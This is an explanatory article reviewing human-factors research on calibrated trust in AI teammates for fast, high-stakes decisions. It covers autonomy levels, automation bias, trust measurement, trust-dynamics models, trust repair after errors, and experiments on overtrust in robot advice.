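# Trust and ethical constraints in AI teammates for fast, high-stakes decisions

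## What is an AI teammate, and what is the right amount of trust in it?

An AI teammate is a machine agent that shares a goal with people and proposes or takes its own actions within the task. The operator is the person who works with it and is answerable for the outcome. Such agents are useful for decisions that are due within seconds or minutes and where a mistake can kill people, such as identifying an approaching aircraft, choosing a target, sorting casualties by urgency, or sending out ambulances. A machine can process sensor data much faster than a person, but it will sometimes be wrong, and the operator may have no time to check.

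Most of the research comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Early work focused on autopilots, factory controllers and alarms. The field has since turned to agents with more freedom of action, often under the name of human-autonomy teaming. Operators who trust an agent too much may fail to catch its errors, while those who trust it too little may disregard its correct answers. An agent that acts in seconds also needs ethical rules set in advance, because people have no time to discuss a moral question during an event such as a missile attack.

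### Tools, decision aids and teammates

A tool does one fixed job and leaves every judgement to the operator. Examples include the radar screen that plots aircraft for an air-defence crew and the bedside monitor that shows a patient's pulse in an emergency department. A decision aid offers a judgement, such as labelling a radar track as hostile or suggesting how urgently a doctor should see a patient, then waits for a person to decide. A teammate does part of the work itself. In air defence, it might take over one sector of sky, work out the order in which to engage incoming missiles, and warn the operator of what it is about to do. In an ambulance control room, it might send crews to the straightforward calls and pass the unclear ones to a human dispatcher.

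Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use the example of a pilot to illustrate the difference between a tool and a teammate. The pilot hands the aircraft to an autopilot without much thought because the autopilot does a rigid job that is easy to verify. The pilot would probably balk at a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a human wingman, although the pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases. With the drone, the pilot has to give up control and believe that the machine will help when it matters. Lyons and colleagues list five things that such a team needs. The machine must have the capability and authority to act, it must communicate, and its communication must let the human partner understand its intent. Both sides need a shared understanding of the task and of who does what, and each must depend on the other's work. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues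 (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, add that the partnership has to last beyond a single exchange, with each side responding to the other over time.

People differ in whether they experience a machine as a teammate. Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder", since both are algorithms underneath. They cite interviews with workers who used technology they considered intelligent, about a third of whom called it a teammate. A definition by function avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether the agent shares the goal and proposes or takes actions, regardless of how the operator feels about it.

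Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, found that the U.S. Department of Defense wanted machines to serve as trusted partners to human operators, though they judged that the systems of that time were still largely tools. Medicine has begun to test this change in role. Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently and the AI then wrote a synthesis. Only the doctor acts in this arrangement, so the system is closer to a decision aid than to an agent that sends out ambulances.

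### Who has the authority to act

Designers and commanders can give the same agent more or less freedom. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody et al., 2022) describes levels of autonomy as varying amounts of responsibility given to agents in the decision process. Three arrangements matter most for fast decisions.

- The operator approves each action. The agent proposes, and nothing happens until a person says yes. Engineers call this a human "in the loop".
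- The operator can veto. The agent announces an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time, which puts the human "on the loop".
- The agent acts alone. The operator decides beforehand which task to hand over and within what limits, and makes no choice about single cases. The human is then "out of the loop".

Delegation means handing a decision to the agent without approving each choice, so it covers both the veto and the agent acting alone.

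Approval and veto differ in practice when the operator does nothing. Suppose a crew has ten seconds to deal with an incoming track, and the operator is still unsure when they run out. The battery holds its fire if it needs the operator's approval, but fires if the operator only has a veto. The operator is equally unsure in both cases, so the default determines the outcome. This difference is easy to overlook in general descriptions of human control. Konaev and colleagues write that humans have kept supervisory control over highly automated military systems, including missile defences, by setting and monitoring tasks, making the safety-critical decisions and authorising lethal force. That description would fit both a crew that approves every shot and a crew that switches on an automatic mode and watches.

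### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The field usually defines trust as Lee and See did in *Trust in automation* (2004), as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the operator's act of following the agent's advice or leaving a task to it.

Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a chain taken from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to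 Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on advice from AI. A dispatcher with forty calls waiting is in roughly that position.

Self-confidence also affects whether trust leads to reliance. One line of research predicts that operators will use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability, so a novice and an expert who trust an agent equally may treat its advice quite differently. Relying on a machine can be sensible even when it does the job worse than its operator would, because handing over one task can free the person's attention for a more important one (National Academies, *Human-AI Teaming*, 2022).

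The basis for trust also matters. Lee and See sort the evidence for it into performance (how well the machine has done), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust based on only one of these can be fragile, which becomes important once the agent starts to make mistakes.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds the agent's reliability, and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but the National Academies cite evidence that distrust is a separate attitude with its own causes, so "undertrust" is the safer word.

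Two further properties from Lee and See explain why an operator whose trust is well calibrated on average can still trust a machine too much or too little in a particular case. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, large changes in the machine's capability barely change the operator's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. If an identification agent is right 95% of the time about high-flying airliners and 60% of the time about small, low drones, an operator whose trust follows the average will overtrust it on the drones and undertrust it on the airliners.

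The standard terms for the resulting behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for the effects on the people left running the system. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

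According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the danger is. For example, if one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, an alarm that catches nearly every hostile aircraft and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones will produce about ten false alarms for each true one. A crew that learns to ignore such an alarm is responding reasonably to its experience, but it will also ignore the true alarms.

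### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine did not flag. Acting on a wrong suggestion is called a commission error, and missing an unflagged problem is called an omission error.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both in one experiment. In it, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed from lists of medicines for nine invented patients. Each list contained one medicine that would have harmed the patient. In some scenarios the software warned correctly about the dangerous medicine, in others it gave no warnings, and in the rest it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and could check them against a drug reference.

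Without any alerts, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, while faulty alerts raised it to 77.8%. Commission errors rose even more sharply. Students wrongly withheld a safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% of those with a false warning. This was a simulation, and experienced doctors might have checked more than students did. Still, both kinds of error came from the same software, and counting only how often students followed bad advice would have missed the cases where they overlooked a dangerous medicine.

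In a later experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found much lower error rates among teams of people who could consult two AI systems while answering quiz questions. Overall, wrong advice misled them in just 1.7% of the cases in which they had been right at first, but this rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Quiz questions are very different from prescriptions, so comparing the two studies reveals little about progress since 2017.

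### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty ways to measure it, more than half of which rely on self-reports.

In the most widely used published questionnaire, the operator rates twelve statements about the system, such as whether it is reliable or deceptive. Because it is long, researchers usually hand it out after a block of trials or at the end, so the score combines moments of high and low trust into one number. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* adds that questionnaires suffer from faulty recall and correspond imperfectly to what people do. Kohn and colleagues also found that researchers most often used a scale they had made up themselves, often a single question such as "how much do you trust this system?". Results from such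 scales are hard to compare because it is unclear which part of trust each one measures.

Ratings during the task recover some of the lost detail by catching changes in trust as they happen. The operator moves a slider or a handset control, or presses a key to report whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last report. The key-press version gives only relative movement, so it needs frequent samples. Every sample takes some attention away from the work, which is a problem for an operator with ten seconds to classify a radar track. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes self-reports as too intrusive for applied settings.

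The remaining option is to measure behaviour, such as how often operators follow the agent, how long they hesitate, whether they check its answers, and when they take over. Researchers can record all this without interrupting anyone. But *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can make the same decision to rely on the agent when only one of them finds it trustworthy. The veto arrangement makes this worse because doing nothing counts as reliance, even if the operator has fallen asleep. Agreement with the agent that an aircraft is hostile also isn't evidence of reliance if the operator would have called it hostile anyway, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

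Some laboratories try to avoid both problems by measuring brain activity, eye movements, heart rate or sweating. These measurements need special equipment. Heart rate and sweating also respond to perceived risk, so it is seriously difficult to separate the effects of trust from those of risk in a task where people might die.

### A worked example: 100 friend-or-foe calls

An invented example shows how trust, reliance and results are related. An operator must label 100 radar tracks as friend or foe. The operator alone gets 70 right, and the agent alone gets 80 right. If we assume for now that their errors are independent, so that an error by one on a track does not make an error by the other more likely, both are right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the tracks. The other combinations of right and wrong are calculated the same way.

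| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 56 | 14 |
| Operator wrong | 24 | 6 |

There are only two possible answers, so the operator and the agent agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. They agree on 62 calls, so the agent gives the operator a reason to reconsider only in the other 38. The agent is right in 24 of those, or 63%, well below its overall 80%. An operator who assumes the agent is 80% likely to be right when they disagree is overtrusting it, even though 80% is its correct average.

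Let *a* be the share of the 24 calls in which the operator follows the agent's correct advice, and *b* the share of the 14 in which the operator follows its wrong advice. The number of right calls is

56 + 24*a* + 14(1 − *b*) = 70 + 24*a* − 14*b*.

| Operator's behaviour | *a* | *b* | Right calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the agent | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Follows it selectively | 75% | 50% | 81 |
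| Trusts it more | 95% | 90% | 80.2 |
| Perfectly calibrated | 100% | 0% | 94 |

The selective operator follows the agent in 25 of the 38 disagreements. With more trust, the operator follows it in about 35 but makes slightly fewer correct decisions overall, because the extra reliance gains 4.8 correct decisions where the agent was right and loses 5.6 where it was wrong.

Relying more on the agent can also help. If an operator cannot tell good advice from bad, *a* and *b* are equal, the formula becomes 70 + 10*a*, and the best policy is to follow the agent every time. In general, extra reliance improves the score as long as *a* rises by more than 14/24, or about 0.58, of the rise in *b*. Between the selective operator and the more trusting one, *a* rises by 20 percentage points and *b* by 40, a ratio of 0.5, which is too low for the extra reliance to help. To get anywhere near 94, the operator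 has to get better at telling when the agent is wrong, and encouraging the operator to trust the agent does not improve that ability.

The common measures would miss most of this. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI. The two operators would be nearly equal in accuracy, while agreement would rise from 87% to about 97% and look like successful teamwork. Better measures count the two errors separately. The over-reliance rate, which rises from 7% to 12.6%, is the share of cases in which the operator was right, the agent was wrong and the operator followed the agent. The under-reliance rate, which falls from 6% to 1.2%, is the share in which the agent was right, the operator was wrong and the operator ignored the agent. Subtracting both rates from 94% gives the share of right calls.

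Published figures are not directly comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. The 1.7% in *AI, Take the Wheel* is a share of the cases in which people were right at first. By that measure, the selective operator's rate is 10% (7 errors in 70 cases). Researchers also disagree about how to count the 6 calls in which everyone was wrong. An older scheme, described by Raees and Papangelis, counts them as over-reliance, which would nearly double the selective operator's rate, from 7% to 13%. A newer scheme leaves them out on the grounds that the advice changed nothing.

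The assumption of independent errors is generous, because operator and agent often look at the same poor radar return, and a track that confuses one will tend to confuse the other. In the extreme case, the operator is never right when the agent is wrong. Of 100 calls, both are then right in 70, only the agent in 10, and neither in 20. Always following the agent and perfectly calibrated trust both give 80 correct calls. The National Academies likewise reason that calibration makes no difference when person and machine succeed and fail on the same cases, and use this to explain why several experiments found that calibrated trust alone did not improve performance. The gain from calibrating an operator's trust therefore depends on how often the operator knows something that the agent doesn't.

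The operator in the example also has time to form an opinion before hearing the agent's, as do participants in most laboratory studies. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made their own decision first, then saw the advice and could revise their decision. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices. An air-defence operator may see the track and the agent's label at the same time. There is then no record of the operator's own first answer, so there is no direct way to tell whether the operator agreed with the agent or just went along with it.

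## How does trust in an AI teammate build, break and recover?

The operator in the worked example followed the agent at a constant rate through all 100 calls. Real operators start with some level of trust, raise it when the agent is right, and lower it, usually by more, when the agent is wrong.

### Disposition, situation and learning

In a 2015 review of research on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines in general. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, including the workload, the risk and how confident the person feels about the task. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about a particular machine, from its reputation or from watching it work.

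A person's general inclination to trust automation seems to matter only moderately to their trust in a new AI teammate. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) asked 65 Dutch military participants how inclined they were to trust automation, then compared the answers with their trust in two unfamiliar drones after each had given one piece of correct advice. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.28, so this inclination accounted for about 16% and 8% of the differences in trust.

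In an experiment with construction-style work, people's trust in a robot rose more after a success and fell less after a failure when the robot delivered things than when it gave them information (*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 2025).

Kox and colleagues describe new users as having a kind of faith in the system. As users gain experience with it, learned trust gradually replaces that faith.

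### Swift trust

An operator who joins a crew in the middle of an attack has no time to gather that experience. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer introduced the term "swift trust" in 1996 for trust that forms without a track record. They described temporary groups such as film crews, whose members have to depend on strangers from the first day and judge them mainly by their roles.

People can also trust a machine before they have worked with it. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* lists the cues that can make trust high at the start of a relationship: a general readiness to trust, dependence on the other party, institutional safeguards, and reputation. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, compares a soldier working with a scouting robot to a climber whose partner holds the rope. The climber can trust a stranger who is known to be experienced, and the soldier can trust a new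 robot because a certified manufacturer built it for the purpose. Signals in the first exchanges also matter. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, reports that in one setting, signs of ability and goodwill predicted whether people complied with an agent's requests better than signs of integrity did.

A crew can't use a new agent at all without swift trust, but that trust is likely to be poorly calibrated. An operator can learn from a certificate that the agent passed a set of tests, but not whether those tests included small, low drones in bad weather.

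### A model of learned trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple mathematical model of what happens next. They represent trust at any moment by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. One can think of *a* as the evidence in the agent's favour and *b* as the evidence against it. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution:

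trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a different fixed weight to *b*. Suppose an operator starts with *a* = *b* = 5, each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 5 to *b*.

| Event | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| One failure | 15 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Fifteen more successes | 30 | 10 | 0.75 |

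One failure erases more than half of the trust an operator gained from ten successes, and it takes fifteen more successes to bring trust back to its earlier level.

Restoring trust to 0.75 takes fifteen successes in a row, however long the two have worked together. Trust of 0.75 means that *a* is three times *b*, so when a failure adds 5 to *b*, *a* has to grow by 15. A long history does make the initial drop smaller. If the operator had reached 0.75 with *a* = 60 and *b* = 20, the same failure would lower trust only to about 0.71. But higher trust takes longer to restore. At 0.90, *a* is nine times *b*, so recovery takes 45 successes in a row. An agent that is right 90% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting fifteen in a row, and less than a 1% chance of getting 45.

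Trust in such an agent therefore never settles at 0.90. Guo and Yang show that if the agent's reliability *r* stays constant, trust approaches

*r w*ₛ / (*r w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

where *w*ₛ is the weight of a success and *w*_f the weight of a failure. With the weights in the example, trust in a 90% reliable agent settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. It would settle at 0.95 for an agent that is right 99% of the time, and at 0.32 for one that is right 70% of the time. The formula gives back the agent's true reliability only if successes and failures weigh the same (or the agent is always right or always wrong). So in this model experience makes trust stable without making it calibrated, and more experience doesn't help.

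That conclusion needs a caveat because the model predicts how people rate their own trust. Someone who rates their trust at 0.64 isn't necessarily estimating that the agent is right 64% of the time, and participants in the experiment behind the model rated the drones' reliability separately. The five-to-one ratio is also invented for the example. Guo and Yang estimated the weights for each person and found that failures generally weighed more than successes, but the ratio varied.

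### How well the model works and what it omits

The data came from 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so they had a reason to rely on the drones' automatic warnings. The warnings were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the person's first ten ratings, and one further rating every ten trials. The root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison is a bit unfair to the older models because Guo and Yang removed those models' inputs about the operator's behaviour, such as when people intervened, so that all three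 would use the drones' record. Operators must still be interrupted from time to time to give the new model ratings. With a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

On average, *a* started higher than *b*, so people leaned towards trusting the drones before seeing them do anything, as swift trust would predict.

The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" updated their trust roughly as described, "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" had constantly low trust. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost throughout. A good record did not win these people over within 100 trials, so a commander cannot assume that it will win over every operator.

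Guo and Yang list several limits of their study. They assume that the agent's ability never changes, that each task ends in either success or failure, and that the operator learns the result immediately. Their participants also had all 100 interactions within about an hour. The assumption about immediate results is a serious limit in air defence, where a crew that holds its fire on an unidentified aircraft may never find out whether it was hostile.

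The formula also counts a missed missile the same as a missed decoy. The order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust, so a failure in the first minute has the same effect on it as a failure in the last minute. Because the formula uses a single number for the whole agent, it can't represent an operator who trusts the agent to identify airliners but not small drones. Nothing the agent communicates can change trust, because only successes and failures count.

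*TIP* (2023) extends this type of model from one person and one robot to teams with several of each. It draws on reputation systems, which let an online buyer judge a seller they have never dealt with. In such a team, what happens with one robot may affect how people see another.

### Does one machine's failure lower trust in the others?

In a 2009 laboratory study, Keller and Rice found that errors by an unreliable aid lowered people's trust in reliable aids that were part of the same system. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. A pilot in charge of several drones, for example, might stop using three good ones because a fourth had gone wrong.

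In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2024), Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested whether one faulty system lowers trained operators' trust in the others, and did not find this effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that thirteen experienced fighter pilots, active and retired, flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot monitored four drones, reported any odd behaviour and then picked one drone to strike a ground target. All four drones worked perfectly in two missions, and one drone made an error in the other four missions. The faulty drone increased the pilots' mental workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three.

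Lyons told Dolan that this was a single study with a small sample and that others need to replicate it in other settings. With thirteen pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in trust.

The set-up also made it easy for pilots to keep their trust in the four drones separate. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper describe what appears to be the same experiment while it was still under way. The error was a drone that lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself, which is mild compared with a strike on the wrong target. If the pilot failed to report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset, so every pilot learned that something had gone wrong. In a real operation, a crew may know only that a target went unreported, not which of its machines missed it.

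Mator and Piper think operators should ideally trust each component according to its own reliability. That is right if the components fail for unrelated reasons. But if four drones run the same software, an error by one is evidence about all of them, and an operator has good reason to trust the other three less. The experiment tried to test something like this by giving the drones either one type name or two ("SNAKE" and "LION") and suggesting that the types differed in capability. This had no detectable effect on the pilots' trust. Lyons thought the scenario may not have given the pilots enough reason to care about the types.

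In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), an error by a human expert who worked with an AI lowered people's trust in the expert but had no significant effect on their trust in the AI or the team. The analysis did not test whether trust fell more for the expert than for the AI, so it only weakly supports the idea that people judge the two separately.

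Failure can also change how the operator treats the machine. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people played a computer game in which they moved boxes out of a house with a robot. Some boxes needed both of them, and players could carry others alone, but very slowly. Half of the players experienced robot failures in their second game. These players trusted and liked the robot less, and became less trustworthy teammates themselves, a measure that included their willingness to help the robot. A drop in trust can therefore harm the team more than the agent's original mistake.

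### Repair after an error

Trust repair is anything an agent says or does to restore trust after a failure, such as apologising or explaining what went wrong. Most experiments on it concern errors of competence, in which the agent tried to do the right thing but failed.

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt ran their drone experiment mainly to study how trust builds, breaks and recovers. They recruited 64 civilians in addition to the 65 military participants. The pandemic ruled out the planned virtual-reality sessions, so participants watched videos of a walk through two abandoned houses, with a different small drone scouting ahead in each. On the first floor, the drone gave a correct warning. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but the viewer then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb that turned out to be defective. The drone then told half of the participants that a faulty sensor was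 the cause and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." The other half heard no explanation or apology. Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale before the error, right after it, and again after a third piece of advice whose outcome they didn't yet know.

| Average trust (1 to 6) | Before the error | After the error | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
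| Military | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points after an apology and by 0.34 without one. Some trust returned even without an apology, perhaps because nothing else went wrong. Neither group regained its original level of trust.

The apology had no significant effect on the military participants. Some of them explained afterwards that a soldier might say "I was wrong" but would hardly ever say "I am sorry". This is plausible, but Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and did not test whether the apology worked better on civilians than on soldiers. With small groups, an effect can be significant in one and not in the other even when it is about the same size in both. The military participants' trust recovered by 0.73 points overall, compared with 0.57 for civilians, so they were not less forgiving.

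In one of the two houses, the drone also stated how certain it was, for example 70% certain that the way was clear. After the error, civilians' trust was 0.43 points higher if the wrong advice had included a percentage. The military group trusted the drone slightly more overall when it gave percentages, but they did not significantly reduce the loss of trust after the error.

These apologies combined an explanation with an expression of regret. An earlier experiment had separated the two. Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams*, sent 66 people on a mission resembling a first-person shooter game. An experimenter secretly controlled a robot that accompanied and advised them. At one point the robot reported no danger just before an enemy appeared. It then admitted to every participant that its advice had been wrong. Some also heard an explanation (the enemy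 was carrying an ally's weapon), some heard "I am really sorry", some heard both and some neither.

Trust recovered clearly in the group that heard both regret and an explanation. Recovery with regret alone narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and recovery with an explanation alone or with neither message was not significant. Kox and colleagues concluded that regret was crucial. But each group had only 14 to 18 people, and the group that heard both messages already had lower trust than the two single-message groups before the robot apologised. It therefore had more trust to regain, which may account for part of its stronger recovery.

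### What later studies found

The best check on these results is a 2025 meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, which pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared trying to repair trust with making no attempt. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations were the most effective strategies, which fits the Dutch experiments. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". A designer who reads only the civilian half of the house-search study would expect far more from an apology than the wider evidence supports.

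*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) ranks an explanation combined with an apology among the most effective ways to repair trust in human-robot work, and cites evidence that specific explanations work better than generic ones. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the results for the main repair strategies as mixed. It cites an experiment with several failures in a row, in which none of the strategies fully restored trust.

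An agent that works through hundreds of radar tracks will probably fail repeatedly. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, a 2023 online study, people trusted a robot significantly less after it broke a promise than after it gave a general apology. An agent that cannot fix its own sensor mid-mission should therefore not promise to do better.

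The effect of repair also depends on the person's disposition. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that people with a strong general tendency to trust were more receptive to apologies. In the construction experiment, participants aged 18 to 24 reacted strongly to both success and failure. They soon lost the trust that an apology had restored, whereas participants aged 25 to 30 kept it longer.

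In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) found that an explanation restored every aspect of trust after an agent made an error. After the agent made a deliberate choice that harmed the person, an explanation restored only trust in the agent's ability.

### Does repair restore calibration, or only trust?

The house-search and shooter experiments show only that trust went up, and an apology can raise trust without making it more accurate. Nothing in the house search suggested that the drone's sensor worked any better after the apology. The apology moved the civilians' trust in the right direction if one error had pushed it too low, but produced overtrust if it had fallen to about the right level, and the data don't show which happened. Participants learned the outcome of only two pieces of advice from each drone, one right and one wrong, which is far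 too few to establish how reliable it was. They also rated their trust but never had to act on it. Kox and colleagues say that the aim is not to maximise trust.

An explanation seems more likely than an expression of regret to improve calibration, because it can help the operator predict the next error. An operator who learns that the robot mistook an enemy for a friend because of the weapon can be more careful wherever the enemy may have captured weapons. "I am really sorry" contains no such information. Yet in the shooter experiment, regret alone came close to a significant recovery of trust, closer than the explanation alone did. A designer who picks messages by how much they raise trust could therefore choose the less informative one. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* points out that explanations can also inflate misplaced confidence.

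Measuring behaviour doesn't by itself show that repair restores calibration. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated evacuation in which the timing of a robot's repair message affected how many people followed it out of the building. Getting more people to follow is an improvement only if the robot is leading them to a safe exit. An experiment would have to keep the agent working at a known reliability after the apology and measure operators' over-reliance and under-reliance rates.

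Designers can also respond to repeated errors by changing what the agent is allowed to do. In the construction experiment, people's willingness to reallocate work dropped after as few as two errors, and *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* suggests that the robot should then automatically ask for human confirmation or switch to a safer fallback. This would limit reliance on a failing agent even if the operator still trusted it too much. For a crew with ten seconds to deal with a missile, though, confirming each action would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

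## Why do people follow a wrong AI when time is short?

People often follow wrong advice from a machine even when they have plenty of time, mostly because they are unsure of their own answer and think the machine is better at the task. Time pressure made this worse in some experiments but had no clear effect or the opposite effect in others. Much seems to depend on whether people see the machine's answer before forming their own.

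### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow a robot whose advice was random. In the first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds. In each round, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

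The participant answered and rated their confidence, and then a humanoid robot agreed or disagreed. The participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid harm by never firing.

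The robot disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right. When it disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In 61.9% of these rounds, their decision about the missile contradicted their first identification. They almost never changed an answer the robot agreed with, so accuracy over all 12 rounds fell only about half as much. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

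The second experiment, with 423 American adults online, produced even more reversals. Participants changed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The reversal rate was 67.9% for those who saw the humanoid, 68.9% for those who saw a plain machine that talked the same way, and 65.1% for those who saw a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box, so a human-like body added very little.

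Participants relied on the robot most when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who stuck to their answer after a disagreement had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave in. Those who gave in were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have deferred without being convinced.

People who rated the robot as more intelligent also reversed their answers more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people followed the robot at least partly because they thought it was competent. However, participants gave these ratings after the mission, and people who have just followed a robot for 12 rounds have a motive to think well of it.

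In both experiments, participants were more reluctant to switch towards killing. They were less likely to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people in real operations might also resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold back.

### Was this overtrust?

The participants trusted the robot more than its random answers deserved, which is overtrust in the sense defined earlier. They were not necessarily unreasonable, because nobody told them how accurate the robot was or whether any of their own answers were right. The robot said that it could be wrong, but it also claimed to be programmed for this kind of image, and it agreed with them in the practice round.

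In the earlier radar example, an operator who couldn't tell good advice from bad did best by following the agent, because the agent was more accurate. Participants in the first experiment were right 72% of the time. Someone who knew only that the robot's accuracy was between 50% (guessing) and 100% might estimate it at 75%, the midpoint, which is slightly better than their own. Following the robot when unsure and ignoring it when confident would then be sensible, and participants did roughly that.

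Holbrook and colleagues argue that people might have inferred from the robot's frequent disagreement that it was faulty, but this disagreement was weak evidence of a fault. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a participant who was right 72% of the time in about 32% of rounds (0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9), or roughly four out of 12. The actual robot disagreed in six. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely from a robot that guesses as from one that is right 90% of the time, so a participant who began with a good opinion of the robot had little reason to abandon it by the end.

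The experiment shows that people rely heavily on a seemingly competent partner when their own evidence is poor. It shows little about time pressure, because participants saw the pictures only briefly but could take as long as they liked to decide. The participants were not recruited as military experts, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting procedures.

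### A robot guide in a simulated fire

Following a machine is harder to defend after seeing it fail. Robinette and colleagues studied this in 2016 with a robot that guided people during a simulated fire. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in this and a later evacuation study, people showed a substantial tendency to follow robots away from clearly marked exits and towards obvious danger, even after the robot had made plain mistakes.

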